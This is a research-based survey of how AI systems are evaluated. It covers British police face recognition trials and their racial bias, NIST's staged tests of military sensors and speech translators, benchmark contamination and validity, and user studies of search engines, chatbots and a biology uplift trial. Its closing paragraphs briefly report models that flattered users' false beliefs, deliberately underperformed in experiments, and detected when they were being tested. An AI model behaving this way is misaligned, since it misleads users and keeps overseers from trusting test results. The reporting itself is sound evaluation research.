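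*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) used the department's 2018 tests to study how cameras affect face recognition for different groups. In the tests, 363 volunteers used 11 commercial systems, and the researchers ran the pictures from every system through the same matching software. For people with darker skin, transactions generally took longer and two pictures of the same person got lower similarity scores. The size of the effect varied greatly between systems and was smallest in the best ones. Since the matching software was the same, the variation had to come from how the systems took their pictures.

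Testing on a street is harder because most passers-by don't pose for the camera and the testers don't know who they are.

### Volunteers in a real crowd

British police use live face recognition in the street. Cameras, often on a van, compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test it under real conditions. Because testers did not know who the passers-by were, Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, planted known people among them. He recruited 405 volunteers, mostly film extras and some police cadets, who walked through the crowd at five police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned the barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass.

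The laboratory later replayed the saved video through the forces' software, NEC's NeoFace, because the volunteers were not on the police's own watchlist, where alerts about them would have disrupted the operation. The laboratory first put the volunteers on a test watchlist to see how often the software found them. Then it took them off and counted how often the software mistook them for somebody else. The test watchlist also held about 178,000 custody photographs, far more than any real one, so that rare errors would show up.

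At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of their passes. In about 4,000 passes by people who were not on the list, it raised 12 false alerts, a rate of 0.3 per cent. Real watchlists at the Met had fewer than 10,000 faces, so Mansfield divided this rate by 17.8 and got 0.017 per cent, or about 1 in 6,000. In the Met's earlier trials, the recognition rate was 72 per cent and the false alert rate was 1 in 1,000. The improvement is large, but the 1 in 6,000 figure is extrapolated from 12 alerts involving seven people, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

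The setting affected the results about as much as who the volunteers were. The recognition rate was 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the cameras, and 91 per cent in thinner crowds. On the busiest day it was 91 per cent for taller volunteers but 77 per cent for those under 170 centimetres, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. In Cardiff a heatwave broke the cameras, and recognition was worse until the testers adjusted the software to suit the replacement cameras.

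Lowering the threshold to 0.56 raised the recognition rate to 94 per cent, but it also raised the number of volunteers who set off false alerts to 33. Of these, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the passes. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups and judged the system equitable. But only seven people had false alerts at 0.60, too few to establish either a difference or its absence, and all seven were Asian or Black. The system recognised Black women on 83 per cent of passes and everyone else on 90 per cent, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

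The study left out several conditions of a real operation. No operator looked at the alerts. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and all five days were sunny. These conditions probably made the recognition rate higher than it would be in practice, though compressing the saved video may have lowered it.

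An officer also can't judge from the two rates alone how far to trust an alert, because that depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, they would set off about six false alerts. If ten of them were on the watchlist, they would set off about nine correct alerts, and 40 per cent of all alerts would be wrong. If only one were on the watchlist, nearly nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

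### A biased search of custody photographs

Police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing a picture from the scene with stored custody photographs. Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million of these. To test the database's software, made by the German company Cognitec, the National Physical Laboratory reused the volunteers' photographs from 2022. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

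False positives, however, varied widely by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04 per cent of searches with photographs of White volunteers, 4.0 per cent with Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent with Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13 per cent of Black, 9 per cent of White and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers who were in the database.

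A false positive can harm a person in the database who looks like the suspect, because the police may investigate them. Who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police are looking for. When the laboratory searched equally for every group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. When it weighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9 per cent, because police arrest relatively few Black women.

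The government published the findings in December 2025. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police forces had already successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The threshold table shows how such a conflict can arise, because a stricter setting protects innocent people but also loses some correct leads. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

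The police replied that people make the decisions. In the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government expressed confidence that training and established procedures protect the public, and it asked the police inspectorate to check. The laboratory did not test those safeguards because human review was outside its remit, so its results don't show whether they work.

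### The same software in the laboratory and in Essex

The 2022 recordings have since become a benchmark. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers replayed the videos through software from another company, Corsight. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 89 per cent of passes, and the laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000.

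At a threshold of 50 and the same watchlist size, the laboratory judged the system not equitable. The system's estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, while national police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000. The public summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists all three thresholds the laboratory considered but gives results only for the two at which it found no significant differences.

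Essex Police commissioned a street test in which University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras during a live operation in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. False alerts were extremely rare. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reported that four of the six involved Black people, who made up 24 per cent of the observations. The researchers called this result suggestive but not conclusive.

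Essex was using Corsight's Apollo 4, according to Gadget Review's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns*. The two studies' findings on ethnicity are more similar than that article suggests in presenting the studies as contradictory. In the laboratory's test, Black men also had the highest recognition rate and White men the lowest, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may also have come partly from the setting, because more of the Black volunteers had walked past on the day with the best results.

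The gap between 89 per cent and about half is harder to dismiss. It shows that a good result on the 2022 videos doesn't guarantee a similar one from a van in another town. The cameras, the threshold and the exact version of the software may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that the force paused its use of the system and later said it believed an updated algorithm had corrected the problem.

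### Police trials as experiments

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Officers used them both to look for wanted people and to test the technology. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics, observed six of the trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The Met preferred to measure false alerts as a share of everyone who walked past, which gave about 0.1 per cent. Both measures are legitimate, the Met's for estimating the risk to an average passer-by and the academics' for judging how much an officer should rely on an alert.

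Fussey and Murray also questioned whether these were proper experiments. The research plan dealt mainly with technical accuracy and didn't explain how the Met would find out whether the cameras helped policing. People in a research study normally agree to take part, but passers-by could hardly give informed consent when officers might treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious. In Mansfield's later study, the volunteers consented, but roughly 130,000 other people walked past the cameras on the days he was recording.

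Police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces in a 2026 trial that cost £320,000, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is an excellent rate of false alerts, but without knowing how many wanted people passed the cameras, nobody can tell whether the system missed any or there were none to find.

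The police argue that the technology has improved and that independent tests now support it. The Met said Mansfield's results had given it the confidence to resume live face recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that the accuracy was still not high enough. Other arguments for the technology don't depend on live cameras. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls it a powerful aid in criminal and missing-person investigations because it gives investigators leads. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year and promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

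In November 2026 the Met was also trying out handheld face recognition with 100 officers, who photograph a person and search for a match on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that officers can scan people without their consent. The police summary of the 2022 tests, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), reports no difference between demographic groups for this use. That is correct for the searches tested, because the software put the right person first in every one. But everyone in those searches was in the database, and the testers retook any blurred pictures. As Mansfield notes, the handheld system worked without a threshold at the time, so it would also have given an officer a list of candidates for someone who had never been arrested.

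## Did governments test AI in its setting before chatbots?

Before chatbots appeared, US agencies also tested AI other than face recognition in staged settings. In the 2000s, NIST tested wearable sensors on soldiers patrolling a mock village and speech translators at a mock checkpoint. DARPA, the military research agency behind many of the speech and search campaigns, funded both technologies and hired NIST as the independent evaluator.

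### The SCORE framework

For this work, NIST developed SCORE (System, Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluations). Schlenoff explains in *Applying the System Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluation (SCORE) Framework* that to learn how a system will perform in the field, testers have to examine its parts, examine the whole, and try it in surroundings like those where it will be used. Earlier tests often covered either the whole system or a few components under tightly controlled conditions.

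Between the component and the system, SCORE adds the capability, which is one thing the product lets a user do, such as sending a picture to another soldier. Testers can ask users about a capability while the rest of the product is still unfinished. For capabilities and whole systems, NIST measures both technical performance and utility, meaning the product's value to its user. Evidence of utility comes mainly from surveys and interviews. (NIST's later ARIA programme also has three levels, but they are tests of the model, red teaming and field testing.)

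The table shows how NIST applied these levels to the speech translators.

| Level | What happened | What the testers held fixed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The system processed recorded speech and written transcripts | All the input | Wrong words, quality of the translation |
| Capability | Two people held a conversation full of proper names | The opening script | Names conveyed in a given time, users' opinions |
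| Whole system indoors | Two people talked at a table in a quiet room | Speakers, scenario, facts to convey, time limit and surroundings | Facts conveyed, users' opinions |
| Whole system outdoors | Two people talked while moving around | Speakers, scenario, facts to convey and time limit, but not wind or all of the noise | Facts conveyed, users' opinions, ease of carrying |

### Sensors on patrol

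ASSIST (Advanced Soldier Sensor Information Systems and Technology) equipped soldiers with cameras, microphones and positioning devices. Software then sorted the recordings to help the soldiers remember and report what they had seen. According to Schlenoff, Weiss and colleagues in *Overview of the First Advanced Technology Evaluations for ASSIST*, NIST's job was to test the software.

The component tests varied one condition at a time. To see how well the software could track a soldier, NIST surveyed 101 points to within two centimetres. Forty-two were inside buildings, and about 20 of the outdoor points were next to walls that weakened the satellite signal. In the gunshot tests, testers fired from lines about 50 to 300 metres away, with wooden buildings in between. A test of sound recognition began with a soldier standing still in near silence. Seven runs later, it ended with overlapping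 sounds and a soldier moving indoors.

NIST tested separately whether the software could find the writing on Arabic signs, read it and translate it. The translation software received text in the format it handled best. Separate tests show where a fault lies, but good results at every stage don't guarantee a good result overall. If each stage succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the software would get only 73 per cent of signs right.

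In other tests, soldiers carried out short missions. Some lasted 10 to 15 minutes and made heavy use of one capability, such as matching faces at a checkpoint. In a longer one, soldiers gathered information about an overnight bombing, then patrolled the market and looked for wanted people. An intelligence officer then had to write a report on the village using what they had collected.

*The Engineer* reported that the soldiers would first write a report from memory and then add what they learned from the sensor data. This procedure measures what the sensors add for the user, which no accuracy score can. But people may remember more on a second attempt anyway, so a comparison group that revised its reports without the data would have strengthened the evidence. *Utility Assessments of Soldier-Worn Sensor Systems for ASSIST* (Steves, 2007) describes the procedures and lessons but not the results,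 so it doesn't show how much the sensors helped.

### A Marine, an Iraqi and a laptop

TRANSTAC (Spoken Language Communication and Translation System for Tactical Use) ran from 2006 to 2010. Its purpose was to let American troops talk to civilians when they had no interpreter. In every system, a speech recogniser turned a Marine's English into text, a translation program turned that into Arabic text, and a speech synthesiser read the Arabic aloud. The reply went through the same steps in the other direction.

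*Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008) describes the July 2007 test of systems from five teams. Ten Marines who had served in Iraq and ten Iraqi Arabic speakers took part, half of them indoors and half outdoors. In each scenario, the Marine had a list of more than 35 points to raise, and the Iraqi had a page of facts to put into their own words. NIST stopped the conversation after ten minutes, and the same two people then repeated the scenario with each of the other systems. Running twenty scenarios on five systems produced about 100 conversations, which lasted nearly 17 hours in total.

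Outdoors, the Marines carried the laptops in backpacks. One checkpoint scenario used a real vehicle, so a driver could respond by opening a door instead of speaking. Neither speaker could look at the screen, indoors or out, because troops would need to watch their surroundings.

Most Iraqi Arabic speakers in the United States knew some English and could have answered the Marine without translation, so indoors NIST gave them headphones that played loud white noise whenever anyone spoke English. The equipment had too many wires to use outdoors.

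Two judges then scored every fact. If the Iraqi's answer was "the house down the road from the mosque" and the Marine learned only "the house down the road", the strict score was 0 and the loose score was 0.5. The number of attempts did not affect either score, but NIST recorded it, along with the time taken.

For the component test, NIST fed every system the same recordings, about 400 utterances in each language, and then accurate transcripts of them. If a system translated the transcript well and the recording badly, the recogniser was at fault. Bilingual judges also checked a sample of the translations word by word, counting mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. NIST reported the result as odds:

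odds of success = words conveyed correctly / errors

A system that conveys 80 words and makes 20 errors has odds of 4. *Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-level Concepts* (Sanders, Bronsart and colleagues, 2008) reports that between January and July 2007 the median odds rose from 1.55 to 4.32 for English into Arabic (about 61 to 81 per cent correct) and from 2.46 to 3.15 for Arabic into English (about 71 to 76 per cent). Some of the gain may have come from easier material. *Applying Automated Metrics to Speech Translation Dialogs* (Condon, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports that the sample the judges scored included conversations re-recorded without hesitations or false starts, which NIST had introduced for the July test.

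A later round tested Pashto translation on smartphones. According to NIST, Marines and native speakers acted out 25 scenarios with three devices. Mobility Engineering's *Two-Way, Freeform, Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems for Tactical Use* instead counts four systems, and describes outdoor mock stations that included a truck for checkpoints and an area representing a family's home. Craig Schlenoff, who led the evaluation, told Seffers in *NIST Evaluates Smart Phone-based Language Translators* that the devices conveyed key words but the translations were "definitely not perfect".

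### Where the measures disagreed

TRANSTAC is useful for comparing methods because NIST tested the same systems with automatic scores, bilingual judges and live conversations. The best-known automatic score, BLEU, calculates the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a translation that also appear in human translations of the same sentence. It then takes the geometric mean of these four shares, calculated over the whole test, and lowers the result if the output is too short.

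In *Automated Metrics for Speech Translation*, Condon, Arehart and colleagues give the example translation "he has stomach pain and always crying he says pain in stomach". Eleven of its 12 words match the human translations, as do 5 of its 11 pairs of consecutive words and 1 of its 10 triples. The gibberish "he has some abdomen and always my and he says in his" has just as many matches.

The judges consistently rated translation into Arabic above translation into English, while the automatic scores consistently ranked them the other way round. The judges were probably right. The recognisers made far fewer errors in English, which should have helped translation into Arabic, and BLEU, an automatic score, suits Arabic badly. Arabic attaches words such as "the" and "and" to the word that follows, its spelling varies, and its word order is fairly free. BLEU also treats a word with a slightly wrong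 ending as a complete mismatch, though a listener would understand it as easily as an English speaker understands "two book".

BLEU did better at ranking systems than at judging conversations. In January 2007, the BLEU scores of five systems translating into Arabic had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of translations that judges found completely adequate, although five systems are very few for such a calculation. In June 2008 the researchers compared three systems on excerpts from 13 conversations, and BLEU's correlation with the judges' ratings was only 0.19. The correlation rose to 0.63 after they stripped prefixes and suffixes from the Arabic words. The recogniser's error rate, which doesn't measure translation, predicted the ratings equally well.

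The judges were also an imperfect standard. Sanders and colleagues measured how closely pairs of judges agreed when rating adequacy on a four-point scale. A score of 0 meant agreement no better than chance, and 1 meant complete agreement. The median was 0.29, or 0.61 when they counted neighbouring grades as agreement. NIST therefore averaged the ratings of six judges.

The judges rated one system's translations into English higher than every other measure would suggest. Sanders and colleagues aren't sure why, but they think listeners may have ignored stray words that the other measures counted as errors. They had expected to find the reverse, low ratings for a system that gets nearly every word right but makes mistakes like turning "there are now landmines" into "there are no landmines". They found no clear case of this.

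The systems ranked somewhat differently in live conversations than on recordings, although the same three mostly beat the same two. Recordings were therefore good enough to identify the weaker systems but less reliable for choosing among the stronger ones.

In the live tests, the systems generally did better outdoors than in the quiet room, even though NIST had designed the quiet room to show them at their best. Users also rated them higher outdoors. Weiss and colleagues suggest that people were more engaged outdoors and may have spoken more clearly over the noise. The Iraqis could also hear the Marines' English outdoors, so the better scores don't prove that the systems coped better with realistic conditions.

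### What the realism cost

Each live test needed two transcribers, two people to check the answers, and staff to run the session, film it and hand out questionnaires. NIST also needed recordings to build the scenarios and component tests, which developers could also use to train their systems. In 2005 alone, the organisers recorded 630 role-played conversations, most of them between a soldier or Marine and an Iraqi speaking through an interpreter. Condon, Phillips and colleagues note that people speak differently through an interpreter than through a machine. Users of a translation device soon learn to speak clearly and briefly, but in one set of recordings reserved for testing, 27 per cent of the segments contained false starts.

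The Iraqis who played civilians in the 2007 test were all US citizens, and some had worked as translators for the American military. They were probably more patient with the device than a frightened driver at a real checkpoint would have been.

Repeating a scenario also put the first system tested at a disadvantage, because the speakers were still learning their parts. NIST added a day of practice, but when it retested that system several days later, the scores still improved. The evaluators planned to test all the systems in parallel next time. The Marines also began to remember the answers. After each reply, they therefore had to report what they had learned from it, so that staff could compare their report with what the system had said.

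Weiss and Schlenoff (2009), in *The Impact of Scenario Development on the Performance of Speech Translation Systems*, found that measured performance also depended on which of two forms of live scenario they used. In NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies*, the evaluators describe a "balancing act" between showing a system in the best light and making the test realistic. Schlenoff's main lesson was to put more effort into planning, because design mistakes are hard and expensive to correct later.

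Live evaluations were expensive for developers too. Stallard's *The BBN TransTalk Speech-to-Speech Translation System* describes a feature that translated the Arabic back into English so that the Marine could check the translation. The most direct test of whether it helped would have been two full live evaluations, one with the feature and one without. BBN, which built the system, considered this infeasible because of the "great expense" of bringing people together from around the country, and used an offline method instead.

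### Why it stayed mostly military

Money is probably the main reason. DARPA required repeated tests of every TRANSTAC system and paid for them. It also had a well-defined use in mind, and NIST could recruit Marines who had done the job in Iraq or Afghanistan. A search engine or general translation program has many kinds of users, so its testers would have had to choose a few uses or stage many scenarios.

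Fixed datasets also suited researchers' daily work. A team could score each new version of its software quickly and cheaply, whereas a live test needed new conversations every time. Condon, Arehart and colleagues call this problem the "conflict between replicability and authenticity". Outsiders could learn little from the TRANSTAC results because data-release restrictions kept NIST from publishing them in detail. TREC, by contrast, gave everyone its collections and answers.

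Some civilian testing was similar. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security asked NIST to develop performance standards for robots that search for disaster victims. *Performance Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Schlenoff, Scott and Balakirsky, 2011) reports that emergency teams tried more than 60 robot models at their training sites. But NIST used what it learned there to design simple tests that anybody could repeat. In one, the operator reads an eye chart through the robot's camera, in good light and in the dark. The test has no pass mark, because a team inspecting cracks in a dark building needs a robot with much sharper vision than a team moving lumber along a road does.

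## How well does a benchmark score predict results in use?

A robot's result on an eye chart is useful to a rescue team only if it predicts how well the robot will see in a damaged building. Buyers of language models face the same problem with benchmark scores. Critics argue that a score can be inflated or measure the wrong thing, and that even an accurate score leaves out the people who use the system and what happens to them over time.

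Some of this criticism is decades old. Karen Spärck Jones, who had helped devise the pooling method behind TREC, argued in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994) that testers should vary a system's environment as well as its settings. She and Julia Galliers called a system together with its surroundings a "setup". A search program might suit trained librarians seeking news reports but not customers searching long contracts, so a score from one setup may not apply to another.

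By 2021, many researchers were treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues objected to this use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They argued that every dataset reflects its makers' choices about what to include, so none can represent vision or language understanding in general.

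### Contamination

Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of questions it has never seen. If a share *c* of the test leaked into its training data and the model memorised those answers, then

score = *a* × (1 − *c*) + *c*

A model that can answer 60 per cent of new questions and has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of a test will score 68 per cent. It will beat a better model that can answer 65 per cent of new questions but has memorised none of the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that many models may have trained on benchmark data and that most developers don't track or disclose this. Outsiders therefore seldom know how much of a test a model has memorised.

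Testers can limit contamination by using blind data, which developers have not seen before the test, as in TREC and NIST's face recognition tests. Keeping test items secret is harder with language models that run only on their developers' computers, because testers have to send the questions there. Contamination is a good reason to distrust old public tests, but new or well-guarded datasets largely avoid it.

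### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

A benchmark score can depend on how the model is made to answer. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes a test of high school mathematics, and many leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter and no working. On one such leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o got only 48 per cent on the mathematics test. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) also let the model answer in its own words and then extracted its choice. GPT-4o did much better this way, so the single-letter test had partly measured whether it could answer without working anything out.

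Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model may find the right option through a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell significantly after researchers added irrelevant information. The answer key can also be wrong. Chang and colleagues note that reviewers found many errors in some parts of MMLU, including the virology questions.

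Better questions and narrower names would solve much of the validity problem with benchmarks. Tests with people also need to be valid, because a study that counts only correct answers misses any extra work people did to get them.

### Scores tuned to the test

A developer can raise a score without seeing any test items by testing many versions of a system and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose twenty versions each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent. On a test of 400 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 74 per cent on average, although the version that earned it is no better than the others. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, warn that relying on leaderboards encourages developers to optimise for the test at the expense of real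 use.

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues compared formulas for ranking search results on 14 old TREC queries. The best formula's average precision was 81 per cent higher than the standard formula's, but on six new queries its advantage was only 17.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the new queries were easier for the standard formula because they had about three times as many relevant documents, so tuning to the old queries may explain only part of the drop.

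Testers can limit tuning by using fresh data for each round and allowing each developer only a few attempts, but they then have to keep paying for new data.

### Search engines and their users

Hersh and colleagues next tested both formulas with people. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students searched newspaper articles for answers to six queries, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. Each person used one formula for three queries and the other formula for the other three. Everyone used the same screen and had 20 minutes per query. The researchers measured the share of all known answers that appeared in the articles each person saved.

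People found 39 per cent of the answers with the better formula and 33 per cent with the standard one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the query about Cuban sugar. Hersh and colleagues concluded that tests with and without users do not give the same results, though they acknowledged that six queries was a small sample.

The averages hardly support that conclusion. Users improved by 18.2 per cent, almost the same as the 17.6 per cent gain in average precision, and a larger study might have found the users' gain statistically significant. The results for individual queries are more convincing. On a query about countries with declining birth rates, the higher-scoring formula more than quadrupled average precision, but people did no better with it.

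One explanation is that people make up for a weak system. In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) asked 24 people to answer factual questions with one of two search systems, and people answered about the same share correctly with either system. But Smith and Kantor point out in *User Adaptation* that people with the weaker system entered three times as many queries.

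Smith and Kantor then tested this directly by paying 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics using Google. During four of the searches, one group saw lists that began with Google's 300th result, presented as the first. Another group saw lists that were usually just as bad. Both groups changed how they searched, and they found as many good sources as people with normal results. The first group did not take significantly longer.

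Larger differences between systems do affect users' results. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad System*, analysed searches by 56 students on 56 TREC topics. For each topic, the researchers chose the best and the worst of three search engines. Each student used the better engine for four topics and the worse one for another four. Students had seven minutes per topic and did not know which engine was which. The table divides the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap between the engines.

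| Gap between engines | Average precision, worse engine | Average precision, better engine | Relevant documents saved, worse engine | Relevant documents saved, better engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.16 | 5.00 |
| Second largest | 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 4.08 |
| Third largest | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 2.49 |
| Smallest | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 1.98 |

The students saved significantly more relevant documents with the better engine in every group except the last. The researchers also sorted the topics by relative difference and found no significant benefit in the group where the better engine scored only about 30 per cent higher. The two systems in Turpin and Hersh's study also differed by about 30 per cent.

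The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the later study probably makes benchmarks look more useful to a buyer than they are. A buyer has to choose a single engine for all topics, and the gap between two engines across all topics will usually be smaller than the gap between the best and worst engine on each topic. The researchers also used the same TREC judgements to score the engines and the students, which may have strengthened the link between the two sets of scores.

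### Chatbots and their users

A person using a chatbot also has to explain the problem, whereas a benchmark question is already written out. Chang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving 396 MMLU questions both to models alone and to people who could chat with a model. Participants could word their messages however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

The benchmark score for single-letter answers differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and the score for answers in the model's own words differed by 10 points. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, when each worked alone and answered in its own words. When people used the models, GPT-4o's lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if the users had first tried the question themselves.

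Only 34 per cent of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user copied the question almost word for word and then submitted the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user with GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. In 64 per cent of these conversations, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Users had often asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by leaving out information needed for a calculation.

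The chatbots still helped. People who first tried a question alone then corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers with a chatbot's help, and changed only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially the weaker model's, which helps to explain why its disadvantage shrank. But they were answering exam questions chosen by somebody else, and they might have explained a problem of their own more carefully.

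*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a medical study led by the University of Oxford, found a far greater loss. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 members of the British public. Each person read about a patient's symptoms, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

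By themselves, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group. The models chose the right kind of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2 per cent. Participants often gave the chatbot incomplete information, and they didn't always use its correct suggestions. However, the patients were invented, and people who are really ill can describe symptoms that a written scenario leaves out.

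### Trials in a laboratory and in clinics

By 2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on some written tests of biology, including tests of how to fix failed experiments. This raised fears that the models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help works in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

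Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with the models and 18.8 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not show that the models were useless.

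Other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a larger share of people reach each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

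The researchers suggest several reasons why the models helped participants less than benchmark scores had suggested they would. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often got genetic sequences wrong, and 40 per cent of participants never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those tested.

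In breast cancer screening, AI software that had done well on stored X-rays also improved detection in routine use. A Swedish trial tested it on about 106,000 women, and *The Lancet* published the full results, by Gommers and colleagues, in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent under the usual system, in which two radiologists read each X-ray without AI. False alarms were no more common with AI support. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

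Conditions in the trial were favourable for using a benchmark score to predict results in the clinic, although the trial did not test how closely the two match. The software receives the same kind of X-ray in a clinic as in a test on stored images, nobody has to put a question into words, and a specialist reads the output.

### Effects that build up over time

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish first-order effects from second-order effects. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a correct or insulting answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of using the system, such as changes in people's habits or jobs. A benchmark can measure only first-order effects because it tests the system on a dataset, without people whose habits could change.

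Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, give the example of a school chatbot that teachers and students come to rely on too much. Every answer could be correct while the students gradually stop working things out for themselves, and scoring individual answers would not reveal this. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, cite a workplace study in which people using generative AI took on more kinds of work and had more fragmented days, although their employers might have expected the AI to free up time.

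Benchmarks miss such effects, and so do most tests with users. The conversations in the ChatBench study took place in a single session. Even the biology trial lasted only eight weeks, though opinions changed in that time. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to think the models less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

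Second-order effects take months or years to detect. In that time, the model, the users and the organisation all change, so it is harder to tell what caused a result. A comparison group helps, but few organisations will stop half their staff from using a tool for a year.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They give three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't foresee every way a system will fail.

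A study of models trained to sound warm illustrates the second reason. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

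Bengio and colleagues say that tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be. Such tests can also underestimate it. In the ChatBench study, people using the weaker model did better than the model alone on 44 per cent of questions and worse on 39 per cent. Some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

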